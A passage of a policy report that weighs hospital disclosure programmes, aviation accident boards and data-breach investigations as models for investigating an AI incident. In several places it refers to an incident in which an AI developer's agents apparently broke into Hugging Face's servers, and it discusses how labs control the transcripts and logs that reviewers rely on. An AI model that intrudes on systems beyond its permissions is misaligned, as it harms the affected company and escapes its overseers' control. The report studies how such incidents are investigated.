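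*Ensuring successful implementation of communication-and-resolution programmes* (Mello, Roche and colleagues, 2020) describes the steps that six Massachusetts hospitals follow. A clinician, patient or lawyer reports the event to the hospital's risk managers, and staff talk to the patient about it. The hospital then investigates, sometimes with outside reviewers. It asks whether the harm was severe, whether medical care caused it, and whether that care fell below the accepted standard. If the answer to all three is yes, or if the patient has already given notice of a lawsuit, the hospital's liability insurer also reviews the case.

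Representatives of the hospital and the insurer then tell the patient they may involve a lawyer. The representatives meet the patient, usually in person, to explain the findings, apologise in a way that suits the case, and ask what the patient needs. They offer money if the case met the three criteria. The hospital also passes any safety lessons to the staff responsible for improving care.

In these programmes, the hospital investigates itself and decides with its insurer whether it was at fault. The patient gets an explanation but does not help write it and cannot veto any of it. Studies of the programmes are therefore evidence about whether the party that caused the harm should tell the victim what it knows, but not about joint reports.

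### Claims in Michigan and Massachusetts

The University of Michigan's health system has run such a programme since 2001. *Liability claims and costs before and after implementation of a medical error disclosure program* (Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues, 2010) examined claims against the health system from 1995 to 2007. After the programme was fully in place, the average monthly rate of new claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 per 100,000 patient encounters, and the rate of lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75. The median time to resolve a claim fell from 1.36 years to 0.95, and monthly liability costs fell by about 59%.

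The estimated drop in claims is 36%, but the data are compatible with anything from 5% to 56%. A before-and-after design also cannot separate the programme's effect from the effects of other changes in those years, and malpractice claims were falling generally in Michigan towards the end of the period. Michigan's health system had its own medical staff and insurance company, so it could decide to admit fault and pay without persuading an outside insurer.

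Mello, Kachalia and colleagues (2017), in *Outcomes In Two Massachusetts Hospital Systems Give Reason For Optimism*, followed the Massachusetts programme from 2013 to 2015. Only 5% of the events led to claims or lawsuits. The hospitals and their insurers found that 91% did not qualify for compensation, and the median payment for those that did was $75,000. Duff-Brown's *In patient injury cases* (2017) counts 989 events and compares the payments with a national median of about $225,000 for patients who won malpractice suits in 2015. That comparison probably makes the programme look better than it should, since people who sue and win may have had worse injuries than people who accept an offer.

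The 5% figure has no comparison group, so we can't tell how many patients would have sued if the hospitals had kept quiet. Programme staff recorded the data, and liability insurers helped to fund the study. The hospitals also judged their own care, and concluded that it had met the standard in about three quarters of cases. Duff-Brown notes that earlier studies of medical injuries found a similar proportion, which is somewhat reassuring.

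A later evaluation, *Effects Of A Communication-And-Resolution Program On Hospitals' Malpractice Claims And Costs* (Kachalia, Sands and colleagues, 2018), added a comparison group by measuring trends at four of the Massachusetts hospitals against those at similar hospitals without the programme. New claims and legal defence costs improved at some of the four, other outcomes did not change significantly, and liability did not get worse at any. This is better evidence than the earlier studies that telling patients the truth need not increase a hospital's liability, but weaker evidence that doing so reduces it.

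However, these hospitals were unusually committed, and Mello and Roche's 2020 paper also describes less successful programmes. Five New York hospitals offered compensation in only one in six of the cases where they judged that substandard care had caused harm. Six facilities in Washington State put 30 events through their programme in 20 months. A developer that announced a policy of candour and then let its lawyers make exceptions would be more like the New York and Washington facilities than like Michigan's hospitals.

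Mello thinks the rate of lawsuits was low because learning why an injury happened defused patients' anger. Patients often sue because they suspect a cover-up. A wrong explanation could have the same effect, though, if the patient believed it. The Michigan study and the 2018 evaluation measured claims, costs and delays, but not whether the hospitals' explanations were correct.

### Asking families what happened

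English researchers have also studied how patients and relatives can contribute to the investigation itself. Staff of the National Health Service (NHS) have had a duty since 2014 to tell patients when something has gone wrong, but it was much less clear how to involve them afterwards. In the Learn Together programme, O'Hara, Ramsey and colleagues (2025; *The Learn Together programme (part A)*) reviewed the literature, analysed hospital policies and held 42 interviews with patients, families, lawyers, investigators and staff. They then wrote guidance with people from these groups.

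In *The Learn Together programme (part B)*, Ramsey, Waring and colleagues (2025) followed investigators using the guidance over 15 months. The study covered 29 investigations, nine of them into suicides, at four NHS trusts (the organisations that run hospitals) and an independent national body for maternity cases. The researchers held 127 interviews, but only 12 patients or relatives took part. In 20 of the investigations, they interviewed only the investigator. They also relied on investigators to invite families, so people who distrusted the hospital may have stayed away. The study is therefore much better evidence of investigators' views on involvement than of families' experience of it.

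Families can supply facts that medical records leave out. *Exploring a root cause analysis team's experience with involving patients* gives as examples the order of events, what people told one another, and the history of a patient's care. O'Hara and colleagues cite two American studies in which patients and relatives could identify an average of three contributing factors. Neither result shows how many of these facts the hospital would have missed, and O'Hara and colleagues say there is limited evidence that involving patients and families changes investigations.

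The maternity body invited families to check a draft for factual accuracy but not to comment on the clinical findings, though some commented on them anyway. One investigator told Ramsey and colleagues that the body had sometimes received wrong information from its clinical advisers and had to change its analysis after a family challenged it. If the investigators had enforced the rule strictly, those errors would have stayed in the reports. A developer that lets a victim correct dates and names but not the explanation of the cause risks leaving similar errors in its own report.

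Involving the harmed party doesn't always change anything. An investigator at one trust had to get a committee's permission to share a draft, then have it password-protected and emailed, and heard nothing back. At another trust, a husband believed surgeons had left a dressing inside his wife, and a senior clinician was certain they had not. The investigator admitted delaying contact with the family because the conversation would be difficult. A victim's evidence is especially valuable when it contradicts the institution's, but that is also when an investigator employed by the institution has the most reason to avoid hearing it.

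### When involvement does further harm

Researchers use the term "compounded harm" for further injury caused by the response to an incident. In the Learn Together study, it came mainly from involving people badly. One patient waited a long time for a report and then had a week, including a public holiday, to comment on it. A bereaved relative received a single email from the investigator and found that waiting and not knowing made the loss more painful. Some families first learned of findings from a coroner or a lawyer, and took this as a sign that the hospital didn't care.

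Contact with investigators could also be risky. One investigator dealt with a mother, a sister and a partner who did not speak to one another, and the mother and sister each wanted the report kept from the other. The partner, who was also receiving mental health care, hurt herself after speaking to the investigator. The study cannot show that the conversation caused this, but investigators reasonably worried about such cases and had little training for them.

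A hospital that involves a family poorly may bring about the lawsuit it fears. A granddaughter of a patient who had died said she would decide whether to take legal action after seeing how the hospital answered her family's questions. According to Patient Safety Learning's summary of the programme's earlier interviews, organisations' fear of litigation led some families to sue.

Investigators generally agreed that involving families was right, and most of their objections concerned the draft report. If they shared it too early, later changes could undermine the family's confidence in the investigators. Families also raised matters outside the investigation's remit, and answering them took time that staff with other jobs didn't have. In one case, giving the family longer to comment meant the coroner didn't get the report in time to call witnesses. These are good reasons to check a draft carefully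 before sharing it. They don't justify having executives sign it off first, as one trust did the one time it tried sharing a draft, because by then a family's comments are unlikely to change much.

The independent maternity body avoided many of these problems. It had full-time investigators, central support and a ten-step process that families could follow. It also gave families a larger role than American air accident investigations do, which exclude victims' representatives. But its distance from the hospitals made it harder to write recommendations that they could carry out. Hospitals could also run their own inquiries at the same time, and one of the body's investigators did not know whether the two would reach the same conclusions. A neutral investigator of AI incidents would probably face both problems.

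### Fewer claims, greater satisfaction, safer care

The evidence for the benefits of disclosure varies greatly. It is stronger for fewer legal claims than for happier patients or safer hospitals, although advocates often present all three as parts of one success. *Patient characteristics of, and remedial interventions for, complaints and medico-legal claims against doctors*, a review of published research, covers five studies of communication-and-resolution programmes. Three found fewer claims, and one had less clear results.

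The evidence on satisfaction is suggestive, and only one of those five studies reported that patients were more satisfied. *Associations between organizational communication & patients' experience of prolonged emotional impact following medical errors* (2025), a conference talk by Sokol-Hessner, included Australian figures on people harmed in care. Among those whose hospitals had made a formal disclosure, 33% felt angry, compared with 56% of the others, and 63% were satisfied with their treatment, compared with 47%. The share who felt depressed did not differ significantly.

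Sokol-Hessner also described an American survey of 451 people who said they had experienced a medical error. According to the Betsy Lehman Center's *CARe Forum study underscores role of open communication in patient recovery*, those who received poor communication or none were 4.5 times as likely to have emotional effects lasting more than a year. However, people who are still upset may remember a conversation as worse than it was, and nobody verified the errors they reported. *Patient and Family Involvement in Serious Incident Investigations* (Ramsey, McHugh and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 27 papers and found that most patients and families valued taking part in investigations if the process was flexible and sensitive.

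There is very little evidence on whether care became safer, which is the outcome closest to the purpose of a post-incident report. The Massachusetts investigations led to new labels for high-risk drugs, radio tags for surgical sponges and a checklist for breech births. These changes are sensible, but they don't show that fewer patients came to harm. The review of published research included 17 studies of ways to reduce complaints and claims, and none of them examined deaths or illness among patients.

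In 2018, Thomas Gallagher, a physician who studies communication-and-resolution programmes, called their link with safety "largely theoretical" (Fierce Healthcare, *Study: Communication-and-resolution programs can cut liability claims*). In 2026, Benjamin and Gallagher (*Responding to harm with compassion, accountability, and transparency*) still listed "actually improve patient safety" among the things the programmes needed to do.

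Hickson, Boothman and colleagues (2025), in *Communication and resolution programs expose hard-to-hear truths*, argue that investigations are more likely to reveal dangers when they focus on safety and are free of litigation delays. This is plausible but still needs testing, and Boothman is a long-standing advocate who co-wrote the Michigan study. The problem may not be limited to disclosure, either. *Decades of failure to prevent harm to patients* concludes from earlier research that current incident reviews of any kind do not effectively reduce preventable harm. Other labs might therefore learn little from even a complete and accurate account of an AI incident unless someone checks that they act on it.

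### When the victim is a company

A patient usually depends on the hospital to find out what happened. A company such as Hugging Face has engineers who can reconstruct an intrusion from its own logs, lawyers who can judge an offer, and an audience for its own report. It can check part of the developer's explanation and contradict it in public. A company's comments on a draft are therefore more valuable than most families', particularly on causes, but they may also be more calculated because the company may be negotiating at the same time.

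The low rate of lawsuits may not carry over to AI incidents. In most of the Massachusetts cases, the hospital told the patient that nobody had made an error, and a patient who believed this had little reason to sue. A developer whose agents have broken into another company's servers can seldom say that. The 9% of events that qualified for compensation are a closer comparison, but the overall lawsuit rate of 5% doesn't show how many of those patients sued.

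The hospital comparison works better for an individual whose data an AI agent has exposed, or for a small organisation without security staff. They would depend on the developer for an explanation much as patients depend on a hospital, and silence or a one-week deadline could harm them in similar ways. But a hospital gives the patient its explanation in a private meeting. If a developer did the same, the victim might be satisfied while other labs and the public learned nothing.

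## The record of transport accident boards

When an airliner crashes in the United States, the companies that built and flew it help the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) collect evidence, but the board decides what the evidence means. This arrangement is called the party system. The NTSB is a government agency that investigates accidents but does not regulate the industries involved. Unlike a hospital, it publishes its reports for everyone who builds, flies or repairs similar aircraft.

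The NTSB relies on the companies partly because it is small. According to its *The Party System*, about 400 employees handle about 2,000 aviation accidents and incidents a year, and about 500 accidents on railways, roads, waterways and pipelines. An agency of that size cannot employ a specialist in every engine and rudder valve.

### Who may take part

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, is automatically a party to air accident investigations. The board has complete discretion over which other organisations become parties, and admits only those that can contribute expertise. After an airline crash, these usually include the airline, the makers of the aircraft and engines, and the pilots' union.

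The NTSB's rules for company representatives are almost the opposite of OpenAI's arrangement with CrowdStrike and its outside lawyers. Companies that take part in an NTSB investigation must send technical staff. The federal rule, as FindLaw reproduces it, bars any representative who holds a legal position or also represents claimants or insurers, and a party that breaks the rule can lose its place in the investigation. Each representative signs an NTSB form certifying that they are there to help with a safety investigation and not to prepare for litigation. Signers also give up any claim of privilege over the material they receive.

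An engineer who notices a crack in a part should point it out to everyone in the room. The board keeps out lawyers because they would want to speak to their clients first. It also keeps out victims' representatives, because they would be gathering evidence for a lawsuit and few of them could add technical knowledge.

The rule is harder on victims than on manufacturers, though both expect to end up in court. According to the form, factual information from the investigation may eventually be used in litigation. A manufacturer's engineers see that information from the first days. *The impact of NTSB reports in civil litigation*, by a lawyer for the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), complains that pilots and their families are rarely parties to the investigation. They seldom see the evidence until the investigation is over, while the board routinely asks manufacturers for their views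 on the final report.

A company such as Hugging Face would be in a better position than those families. It resembles an airline whose aircraft had a design fault, because it suffered the harm, knows its own operations, and may have made mistakes too. Its engineers could qualify as party representatives, although a person whose data an agent had exposed probably could not.

### Agreeing on the facts

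An investigator-in-charge leads the work and divides it among groups, each covering a subject such as engines, flight controls, weather or the crew's performance. A specialist from the board chairs each group, and the parties assign people with relevant knowledge. Each group examines the parts and records together, so an airline's mechanic can watch the manufacturer's engineer test a valve. Its members agree on field notes before they leave the scene. The chair turns these notes and the laboratory results into a factual report, which the members check for accuracy.

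Work at the scene makes up less than 10% of an NTSB investigation, according to AIN's *A glimpse at how NTSB conducts investigations* (2007). Investigators spend one to three weeks there, then move on to records, suppliers and laboratories. One investigation lasted four and a half years, and a company that becomes a party to an investigation commits its staff until it ends.

The board may show one party's confidential information to the others, though it must protect that confidentiality as far as it can. This resembles the pooling of evidence in the invented ten-fact example, except that a neutral author decides what to publish. Representatives may tell their own companies about a hazard that needs fixing, but they may not release information publicly without the board's approval.

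Pooling information still depends on the parties handing over what they have. The board investigated the explosion of TWA flight 800 off New York in 1996 and traced it to the centre fuel tank. In 1980 Boeing had studied overheating around that tank in the military version of the aircraft, but the board did not receive the study until 1999. Boeing said that its civil and military divisions had not connected the study with the explosion. The board could hardly have demanded the study earlier, because it did not know that the study existed.

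### Why only the staff write the analysis

Once the factual record is nearly complete, each party may tell the board what it thinks the evidence shows. The Code of Federal Regulations (2022) calls these submissions "proposed findings". A party may also propose a probable cause and safety recommendations, and it must send copies of its submission to the other parties. The board puts the submissions in its public file, so readers can compare the conclusions each company proposed with those in the report.

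The parties do not help write the analysis. The board's staff draft it, and the board's members (up to five) discuss it and vote on it at a public meeting. The parties may attend but not speak. A party that has new evidence or can point to an error may later petition the board to reconsider.

The crash of USAir flight 427 near Pittsburgh in 1994, which killed 132 people, shows why this division of labour matters. The Boeing 737 flew into turbulence from another aircraft, rolled left and dived. Boeing and the pilots' union agreed that the rudder had swung fully left but disagreed about why. Boeing argued there was no proof of a malfunction, and that a startled pilot might have pressed the left pedal and held it down. The union blamed the rudder system. In 1999 the board concluded that a jammed valve had most likely moved the rudder the opposite way to the pilot's command, and the FAA later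 ordered a redesign.

If Boeing and the pilots' union had needed to sign a single report, they could have described only how the rudder moved. Other 737 operators would then have had no reason to replace the rudder valve. The students who read the motorcycle file disagreed in the same way as Boeing and the union.

### Keeping the conclusions out of damages suits

A company might fight harder over a report's wording if a jury were going to read it. Section 1154(b) of title 49 of the U.S. Code therefore bars any part of a board report from being "admitted into evidence or used in a civil action for damages" arising from a matter mentioned in the report.

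The board's regulations apply the ban only to the report in which the board gives its conclusions, including the probable cause, and not to its investigators' factual reports. A federal appeals court accepted this distinction in Chiron v. NTSB in 1999. Alan Armstrong Law, an aviation law practice, contrasts the regulation with the statute's "clear and unambiguous language". According to CSH Law's *What information from an NTSB report is admissible evidence in court*, at most the factual portions are admissible, and a judge may still exclude witness statements in them as hearsay. The board's investigators can testify about what they observed, but not about their opinions on the cause.

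Companies that helped with an investigation also use the ban. After a United Airlines jet crashed at Sioux City, Iowa, in 1989, injured passengers and bereaved families planned to show the board's report to a jury. United and General Electric, which had made the engine that failed, asked the judge to exclude it, according to *In Re Air Crash Disaster at Sioux City, Iowa* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, 1991).

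A lawyer cannot get around the ban by having an expert repeat the board's conclusions. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes a helicopter case in which the judge struck out both the report and the parts of an expert's statement that relied on it. The expert needs to start from the underlying facts. After a private review, a court can order the release of more of a cockpit transcript than the board has published if a fair trial requires it.

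The statute therefore gives a company limited protection for candour. If an engineer shows investigators a cracked part, that fact may later reach a jury, but the government agency's conclusions about why the part cracked and who should have noticed will not. This probably makes the analysis easier to write honestly, because harsh criticism in it does not directly cause anyone to lose a lawsuit.

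A developer that publishes its own post-incident report has no such protection. American courts generally let a claimant use a company's own statements against it, including those about causes. A lawyer advising a lab therefore has good reason to recommend a report with a detailed chronology and very little analysis, but that report would leave out much of what other labs need.

### The conflict of interest that RAND described

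By the late 1990s, the TWA and USAir investigations had strained the board's resources. Its chairman, Jim Hall, asked the RAND Corporation, a research institute, to examine how well the board could investigate major accidents. RAND's researchers studied the board's staffing, its workload and its dealings with the parties.

*Safety in the Skies* (Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues, 2000) concluded that the party system had a built-in conflict of interest, because the companies whose engineers the board needs most after a crash are also the most likely defendants. This could distort an investigation or lead the public to believe it had. Overworked investigators would also find it hard to check a manufacturer's calculations without asking the manufacturer. The argument rests largely on the parties' incentives and the board's limited means. It is a good reason to distrust the system in a technically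 difficult case with very large damages at stake, but it does not show how often the parties have misled the board.

Lebow and colleagues at RAND wanted to strengthen the party system rather than abolish it. They recommended that the board bring in more independent experts, for example from universities and government laboratories, so that it would depend less on the parties for analysis. They also recommended a fuller statement of causes, because a single "probable cause" encourages each party to argue that the cause lay elsewhere. Their other proposals covered management, staffing, training and laboratories.

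The board did some of this. It opened a training centre in Virginia in 2003 and rewrote its rules for investigations in 2017. But it still issues a probable cause, usually with a list of contributing factors, and its workforce is about the same size as when RAND studied it. It still begins its explanation of the party system with the need to stretch limited resources. The conflict of interest that RAND described therefore remains, and the board manages it mainly by enforcing its rules.

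### Speaking out of turn

Companies are most tempted to break those rules just after an accident, when the public is paying attention and the board has not yet published anything. The Code of Federal Regulations (2006) already allowed the board to remove a party that behaved "in a manner prejudicial to the investigation". Two cases show what removal can achieve.

In March 2018, a Tesla Model X steering itself with the company's Autopilot system hit a highway barrier in Mountain View, California, killing its driver. Within a week, Tesla announced that the driver had received several warnings earlier in the trip to hold the wheel, and that the car had not detected his hands on it in the six seconds before the crash. Both statements were true, but the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report in June added that the warnings had come more than 15 minutes before the crash. It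 also said that the car had detected the driver's hands for 34 of the last 60 seconds and had sped up in the last three.

The board removed Tesla as a party to its investigation in April 2018 for releasing information that investigators had not yet checked. Tesla said it had chosen to withdraw because the board would not let it inform the public. The board continued the investigation and in 2020 blamed the crash on Autopilot's limitations and the driver's inattention, which was probably due to a game on his phone. It also criticised Tesla's system for checking that drivers were paying attention.

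Boeing's case began in January 2024, when a panel that filled an unused doorway blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 in flight. At a briefing for journalists in June, a Boeing executive disclosed details of the investigation and offered an explanation for the missing bolts that had left the panel loose. The board called this a blatant violation of its rules, which it said few organisations knew better than Boeing. Boeing, which apologised, remained a party to the investigation, but the board stopped sharing investigative information with it, said it would subpoena the records it needed, and barred it from questioning other participants at a hearing in August.

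The 2024 sanction against Boeing was better designed than expulsion, which also removes a party's engineers, whom the board admitted because it needed them. The sanction withdrew what Boeing gained from taking part but kept its obligations in place. This only works if the investigator can get evidence from an unwilling company, and an outside reviewer who depends on a lab's invitation cannot make an equivalent threat.

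Neither sanction undid the publicity. Tesla had already told the public about the driver's hands, and the correction came more than two months later. A ban on early statements after an AI incident would also block useful ones. Hugging Face's first notice helped other companies because it came out within days. A sensible rule would allow urgent warnings and confirmed facts but forbid early explanations of the cause.

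### The international rule

When an air crash involves more than one country, the investigation follows Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs international civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, maintains the annex. The sole objective of an Annex 13 investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability.

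Under Annex 13, the country where an aircraft crashes normally investigates. The countries that registered, operated, designed and manufactured the aircraft may each appoint an accredited representative, with advisers. When a Boeing aircraft crashes abroad, Boeing's engineers usually advise the American representative. Accredited representatives can examine the wreckage, see the relevant evidence and join discussions of the findings and causes. They therefore have a larger role than parties to an American investigation. Countries whose citizens died have fewer rights, so Annex 13 also gives the aircraft's builders more access than it gives the victims.

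The investigating country sends a draft of the final report to the participating countries, which normally have 60 days to comment. It must then either change the draft to include the substance of a comment or, if the commenting country wishes, append the comment to the report. Appended comments must concern specific technical points that the countries could not agree on.

This procedure lets a participant record its disagreement without giving it a veto. The investigator still controls the main text, and readers can find the objection next to the passage it disputes. However, only countries have this right, so a manufacturer or airline must persuade a government to adopt its objection. ICAO also has no practical way to force an investigating country to print an objection.

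An official investigator may also have a stake in the result, because the government that appoints it may own the airline, run air traffic control or license the pilots. Such an investigator has legal power over evidence but is not fully neutral. Crashes on which official investigators disagreed show how much this can matter.

### Two governments, one set of recorders

EgyptAir flight 990 crashed into the Atlantic off Massachusetts in October 1999, killing all 217 people on board. Because the aircraft came down in international waters, Egypt had the right to investigate, but it handed the task to the American board. Both countries could study the flight data recorder and the cockpit recording.

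American and Egyptian investigators disagreed about the cause of the crash. In 2002 the American board attributed it to the relief first officer's control inputs but did not determine why he had made them. Egypt's civil aviation authority rejected this and pointed to a possible mechanical failure in the elevators, the tail surfaces that pitch the nose up or down. The left and right elevators had moved in opposite directions in the final seconds. The American board thought this happened because the captain had returned to the cockpit and was pulling back on the controls while the first officer pushed forward.

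Both governments had obvious interests, since Egypt owned the airline and the aircraft was American. Readers could still judge one conclusion more likely than the other, because the American board had tested the proposed failures and found none that would both match the recorded movements and prevent the crew from recovering. Its report included Egypt's objections, so anyone could look for a flaw in those tests. Comparing the two positions would have been much harder if each government had only issued a press statement.

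The procedure failed after Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157 people. A faulty sensor had activated software on the Boeing 737 MAX that repeatedly pushed the nose down. Ethiopia's investigators published their final report in December 2022. The NTSB had asked them to append its detailed comments, but by its account they included only a link to an outdated version. The NTSB published its comments a few days later, and the French accident board published its own in January 2023.

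The Ethiopian, American and French investigators all agreed that the software was central to the accident. The Americans and the French thought the Ethiopian report gave too little attention to the crew's actions. The Ethiopians attributed the sensor's failure to electrical faults that dated from when the aircraft was built, whereas the Americans thought an object, most likely a bird, had struck it.

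The French also criticised the crew, and they had less reason than the Americans to defend Boeing, because France is home to its main rival, Airbus. A French company helped to make the engines, but nobody was blaming those. When two witnesses with different interests agree, their agreement is better evidence than either statement alone. Readers of the Ethiopian report alone would not have known that the two countries agreed, because the French comments and the final American ones were on other websites.

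### Air India 171

In June 2025 an Air India Boeing 787 crashed shortly after taking off from Ahmedabad, killing 260 people on board and on the ground. India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (AAIB) is still investigating, but its preliminary report said that the two switches that control fuel to the engines had moved to "cutoff" moments before the crash (Rose and Lewis, 2025, *Preliminary report says fuel switches were cut off*).

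Claims Journal's *Air India Crash Probe Enters Final Stages After Cockpit Recorder, Psychology Reviews* (2026) reported that some American officials thought early on that the cockpit recording supported the view that the captain had cut off the fuel. India's AAIB said it was too early for definite conclusions. The United States and India had also quarrelled over where to examine the recorders and how fast to work. FLYING's *U.S., India Officials Spar Over 787 Crash Investigation* reported that the American board had threatened to withdraw.

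Others reject the suggestion that a pilot was responsible. BBC's *Blame game over Air India crash goes on* reports a Captain Singh's theory that an electrical disturbance made the engine-control computer shut off the fuel. On this theory, the flight recorder may have accurately registered an electronic command, and it would be wrong to infer from its data that someone had moved the switches. By July 2026 investigators had found no abnormality in the switches' locking mechanism, according to IANS's *Air India Crash* (2026), but that does not by itself rule out an electrical fault elsewhere. They were still examining the complete thrust control module at the manufacturer's facility in Seattle, so even a state investigator with legal powers needed help from a company with a stake in the outcome to test the evidence.

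The captain's father, Pushkar Raj Sabharwal, has asked India's Supreme Court for a separate independent inquiry. Officials had visited his home and, he said, implied that his son had cut off the fuel. In its reply, the AAIB said media speculation blaming the pilots had made some witnesses "restrictive and non-responsive". It also told the court that Indian law absolutely prohibits it from giving the cockpit recordings to an outside committee or the public, as The Pioneer's *Draft final probe report in Ahmedabad plane crash to be ready* (2026) reported.

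Confidentiality protects witnesses and lets pilots speak freely in a cockpit. In this case it has also left the public with a preliminary report, leaks and rival theories that no one outside the investigation can check against the recording. The people who distrust the AAIB most have no right to comment on its draft, because Annex 13 gives that right only to countries. According to the government, a pilots' federation could only submit its views, which the AAIB would consider if it found this necessary (The Pioneer, *Final report of AAIB in Ahmedabad plane crash to be filed*, 2026). In August the federation asked for a formal hearing before the report became final (IANS, *AI-171 crash probe*, 2026).

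In September the Foundation for Aviation Safety, an American campaign group, accused the AAIB of withholding maintenance records and flight data. According to Gajara's *US Aviation Safety Group Accuses AAIB Of Withholding Critical Data*, the AAIB replied that it was examining documents the group had supplied through a British expert.

The government had promised the court a sealed draft in the first week of October. On November 18 it said the investigation was at the "fag end" and asked for an adjournment of two to three weeks (Business Standard, *Investigation into deadly Air India crash in final stage, says govt*, 2026). Mehta's *Air India AI 171 Crash* reports that the petitioners objected to the repeated delays and that the court chose to wait for the report before deciding what to do next. Under Annex 13, a final report should be published within a year if possible, and that year ended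 in June.

### What AI incidents lack

Accident boards have stronger evidence than hospital disclosure programmes that they have changed what other organisations do. By the American board's own count, recipients have acted favourably on more than four in five of its safety recommendations. The Department of Transportation must reply within 90 days to recommendations addressed to it. The count does not show how many accidents these changes prevented, but keeping it requires the board to check whether its reports had any effect. No one has a comparable duty to check what other labs do after reading OpenAI's report.

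The board's work depends on its legal power to take custody of wreckage, inspect premises and subpoena records. It did not have to bargain with Boeing for documents in 2024, whereas Wijk and colleagues could read only the transcripts that OpenAI let them see. An attorney general can also subpoena a developer, but is looking for violations of the law, which gives the company a strong reason not to volunteer anything. Even with its legal powers, the board could not get records of the work on the Alaska Airlines panel, apparently because nobody had made any, or the factory's security video, which had been overwritten. A future AI investigator could have the same problem if a lab had not logged an agent's actions or had deleted the logs on schedule.

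Repeated dealings make the power easier to use. Boeing and the large airlines know that they will meet the American board again and that a reputation for hiding evidence would hurt them. The board will investigate the next crash whether or not Boeing liked its last report. Leading labs may also expect more than one incident, but at present the reviewer is the one that needs to stay on good terms with the lab, as Wijk and colleagues acknowledged.

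Flight recorders give investigators a record that the parties do not control. Regulations specify what an airliner's recorders must capture, and government laboratories can read them. An AI developer decides what its transcripts include and how long to keep them. Hugging Face's server logs and the code published in Swarm traces were independent of OpenAI, but neither could replace the complete transcripts.

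Cars with automated driving are a closer comparison than airliners. When the board investigated an earlier fatal Tesla crash, in Florida in 2016, it had to rely on Tesla to convert the car's data into readable form because no commercial tool could do it. The board could still compare the data with the wreckage and the road. After an AI incident, an investigator who doubted a developer's transcripts could check the model's recorded actions against the victim's logs, but would have very little to check its written reasoning against.

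Accident boards can also spend years on an investigation, because an aircraft type stays in service for decades. The rudder finding came four and a half years after the Pittsburgh crash, when thousands of 737s still needed the repair. An AI model may be obsolete within months. OpenAI published its technical report about six weeks after the intrusion ended, soon enough that a rival lab could still use the findings. A report four years later might describe software that nobody runs any more, although its findings about monitoring or staff decisions could still apply.

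The boards partly address this problem by issuing preliminary facts within about a month and urgent recommendations whenever they find a hazard, while the analysis continues. An AI investigator could do the same if the evidence survived long enough to analyse. Wreckage can sit in a hangar for years, but a lab may retrain a model, rebuild a test environment or delete old logs as part of its normal work. Within days of the incident, someone would have to order the lab to preserve the exact model, its instructions and the test environment, before anyone knew which of them mattered.

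## What data breach investigations show

Data breaches are the closest precedent for an incident like the one at Hugging Face, because the evidence is mostly computer logs, and a supplier and its customer often hold different parts of it. After a breach, an American company often calls a lawyer first, and the lawyer then hires and directs the specialists who work out what happened. The American accident board, by contrast, keeps lawyers out of its investigations. Many breach investigations end without a written report, even for the company that paid for the work.

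### How lawyers took charge

Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, describe this system from 69 interviews with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others. They interviewed lawyers at 70% of the law firms that had ties to more than two major cyber insurers, which covers much of the market. They took notes because recording had made early participants uncomfortable, and later asked everyone to check a summary of the findings. They did not interview companies' own general counsel, and they acknowledge that interviews can't establish how common a practice is.

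Privilege takes two forms. Attorney-client privilege protects communications with lawyers and, since a 1961 ruling, with experts whom a lawyer needs in order to advise. Work-product protection covers material that someone prepares because they expect a lawsuit. Neither protects the underlying facts, so people suing over a breach can usually obtain the server logs. A forensic report is more useful to them because it explains the logs and may identify which of the company's security measures failed.

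Investigators the company hires directly are less likely to qualify for either protection, so the lawyer usually signs a three-way contract with them and the company. Insurers encouraged this arrangement. The first breaches that companies had to announce mostly involved personal data, and lawsuits were among the largest costs, so insurers brought in lawyers at the start. They kept doing so for ransomware attacks, which lead to fewer lawsuits. One investigator said that many of the emergency numbers on cyber insurance policies connect to a law firm. CrowdStrike, which later assisted OpenAI's outside lawyers, reported that outside lawyers directed 49% of its 2020 investigations.

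A few law firms now control a large share of data breach investigations, and forensic firms depend on them for future work. One investigator told Schwarcz and colleagues that the lawyer was "the most important client". Others hesitated to suggest tests that the lawyer had not requested.

### Reports that nobody writes

None of the 23 lawyers in the study always asked for a written report, and about half normally told the forensic firm not to produce one. One investigator estimated that lawyers requested a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because it would have to "document all the screw ups".

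A written report was less likely when the findings were worse, so the companies that others could learn most from are the least likely to have their failures on record. Several lawyers said they would avoid a report if the client had very poor security, had responded badly or was likely to be sued. One lawyer commissioned a full report only when the breach had affected nobody outside the company, because there was then no risk of anyone seeing it.

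When lawyers did allow a report, they edited it. One lawyer told investigators not to use adjectives or adverbs. A former investigator recalled arguing for two or three days with lawyers who did not want the report to call a server vulnerable. Some of this editing was reasonable. One preliminary report accused a company of "a pervasive culture of non-compliance", which is a judgment on a whole workforce. First guesses about a breach are also often wrong. In one case, a chief executive blamed the IT director's infected computer until timestamps showed that the breach had started earlier.

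Lawyers were particularly wary of recommendations. If investigators list nine improvements and the company makes three, anyone who sues after the next breach can point to the six it didn't make. Many lawyers preferred to pass the advice on orally or rewrite it in their own memo, and investigators compared the result to a game of telephone. One investigator noted that nobody would read out 7,000 network addresses on a call. Without written advice, IT departments also find it harder to persuade senior managers to pay for repairs.

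Outsiders learn even less. Insurers almost never received written findings. One insurance broker said lawyers sometimes showed insurers slides but would not let them keep copies or photograph the screen. An underwriter whose company had lost heavily to ransomware in 2020 said the company then rebuilt its pricing model from the underwriter's own understanding, "not from real data". A rival firm is unlikely to find out which defences worked when insurers that pay for thousands of breaches cannot.

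### The rulings behind the caution

Lawyers traced much of their caution to a case involving the American bank Capital One. In 2019 an intruder stole data on about 100 million of its customers. The day after discovering the theft, the bank hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, and the two hired the forensic firm Mandiant to work under Debevoise's direction. Customers sued and asked for Mandiant's report.

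In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to hand over Mandiant's report on the breach. The court asked whether Mandiant would have written essentially the same report if nobody had expected a lawsuit, and the bank could not show that the report would have been different. Mandiant had already been under contract to provide almost identical services before the breach, and the bank had first paid it from a business budget. The law firm Willkie (2020) says that about fifty employees, four regulators and an accounting firm had received the report.

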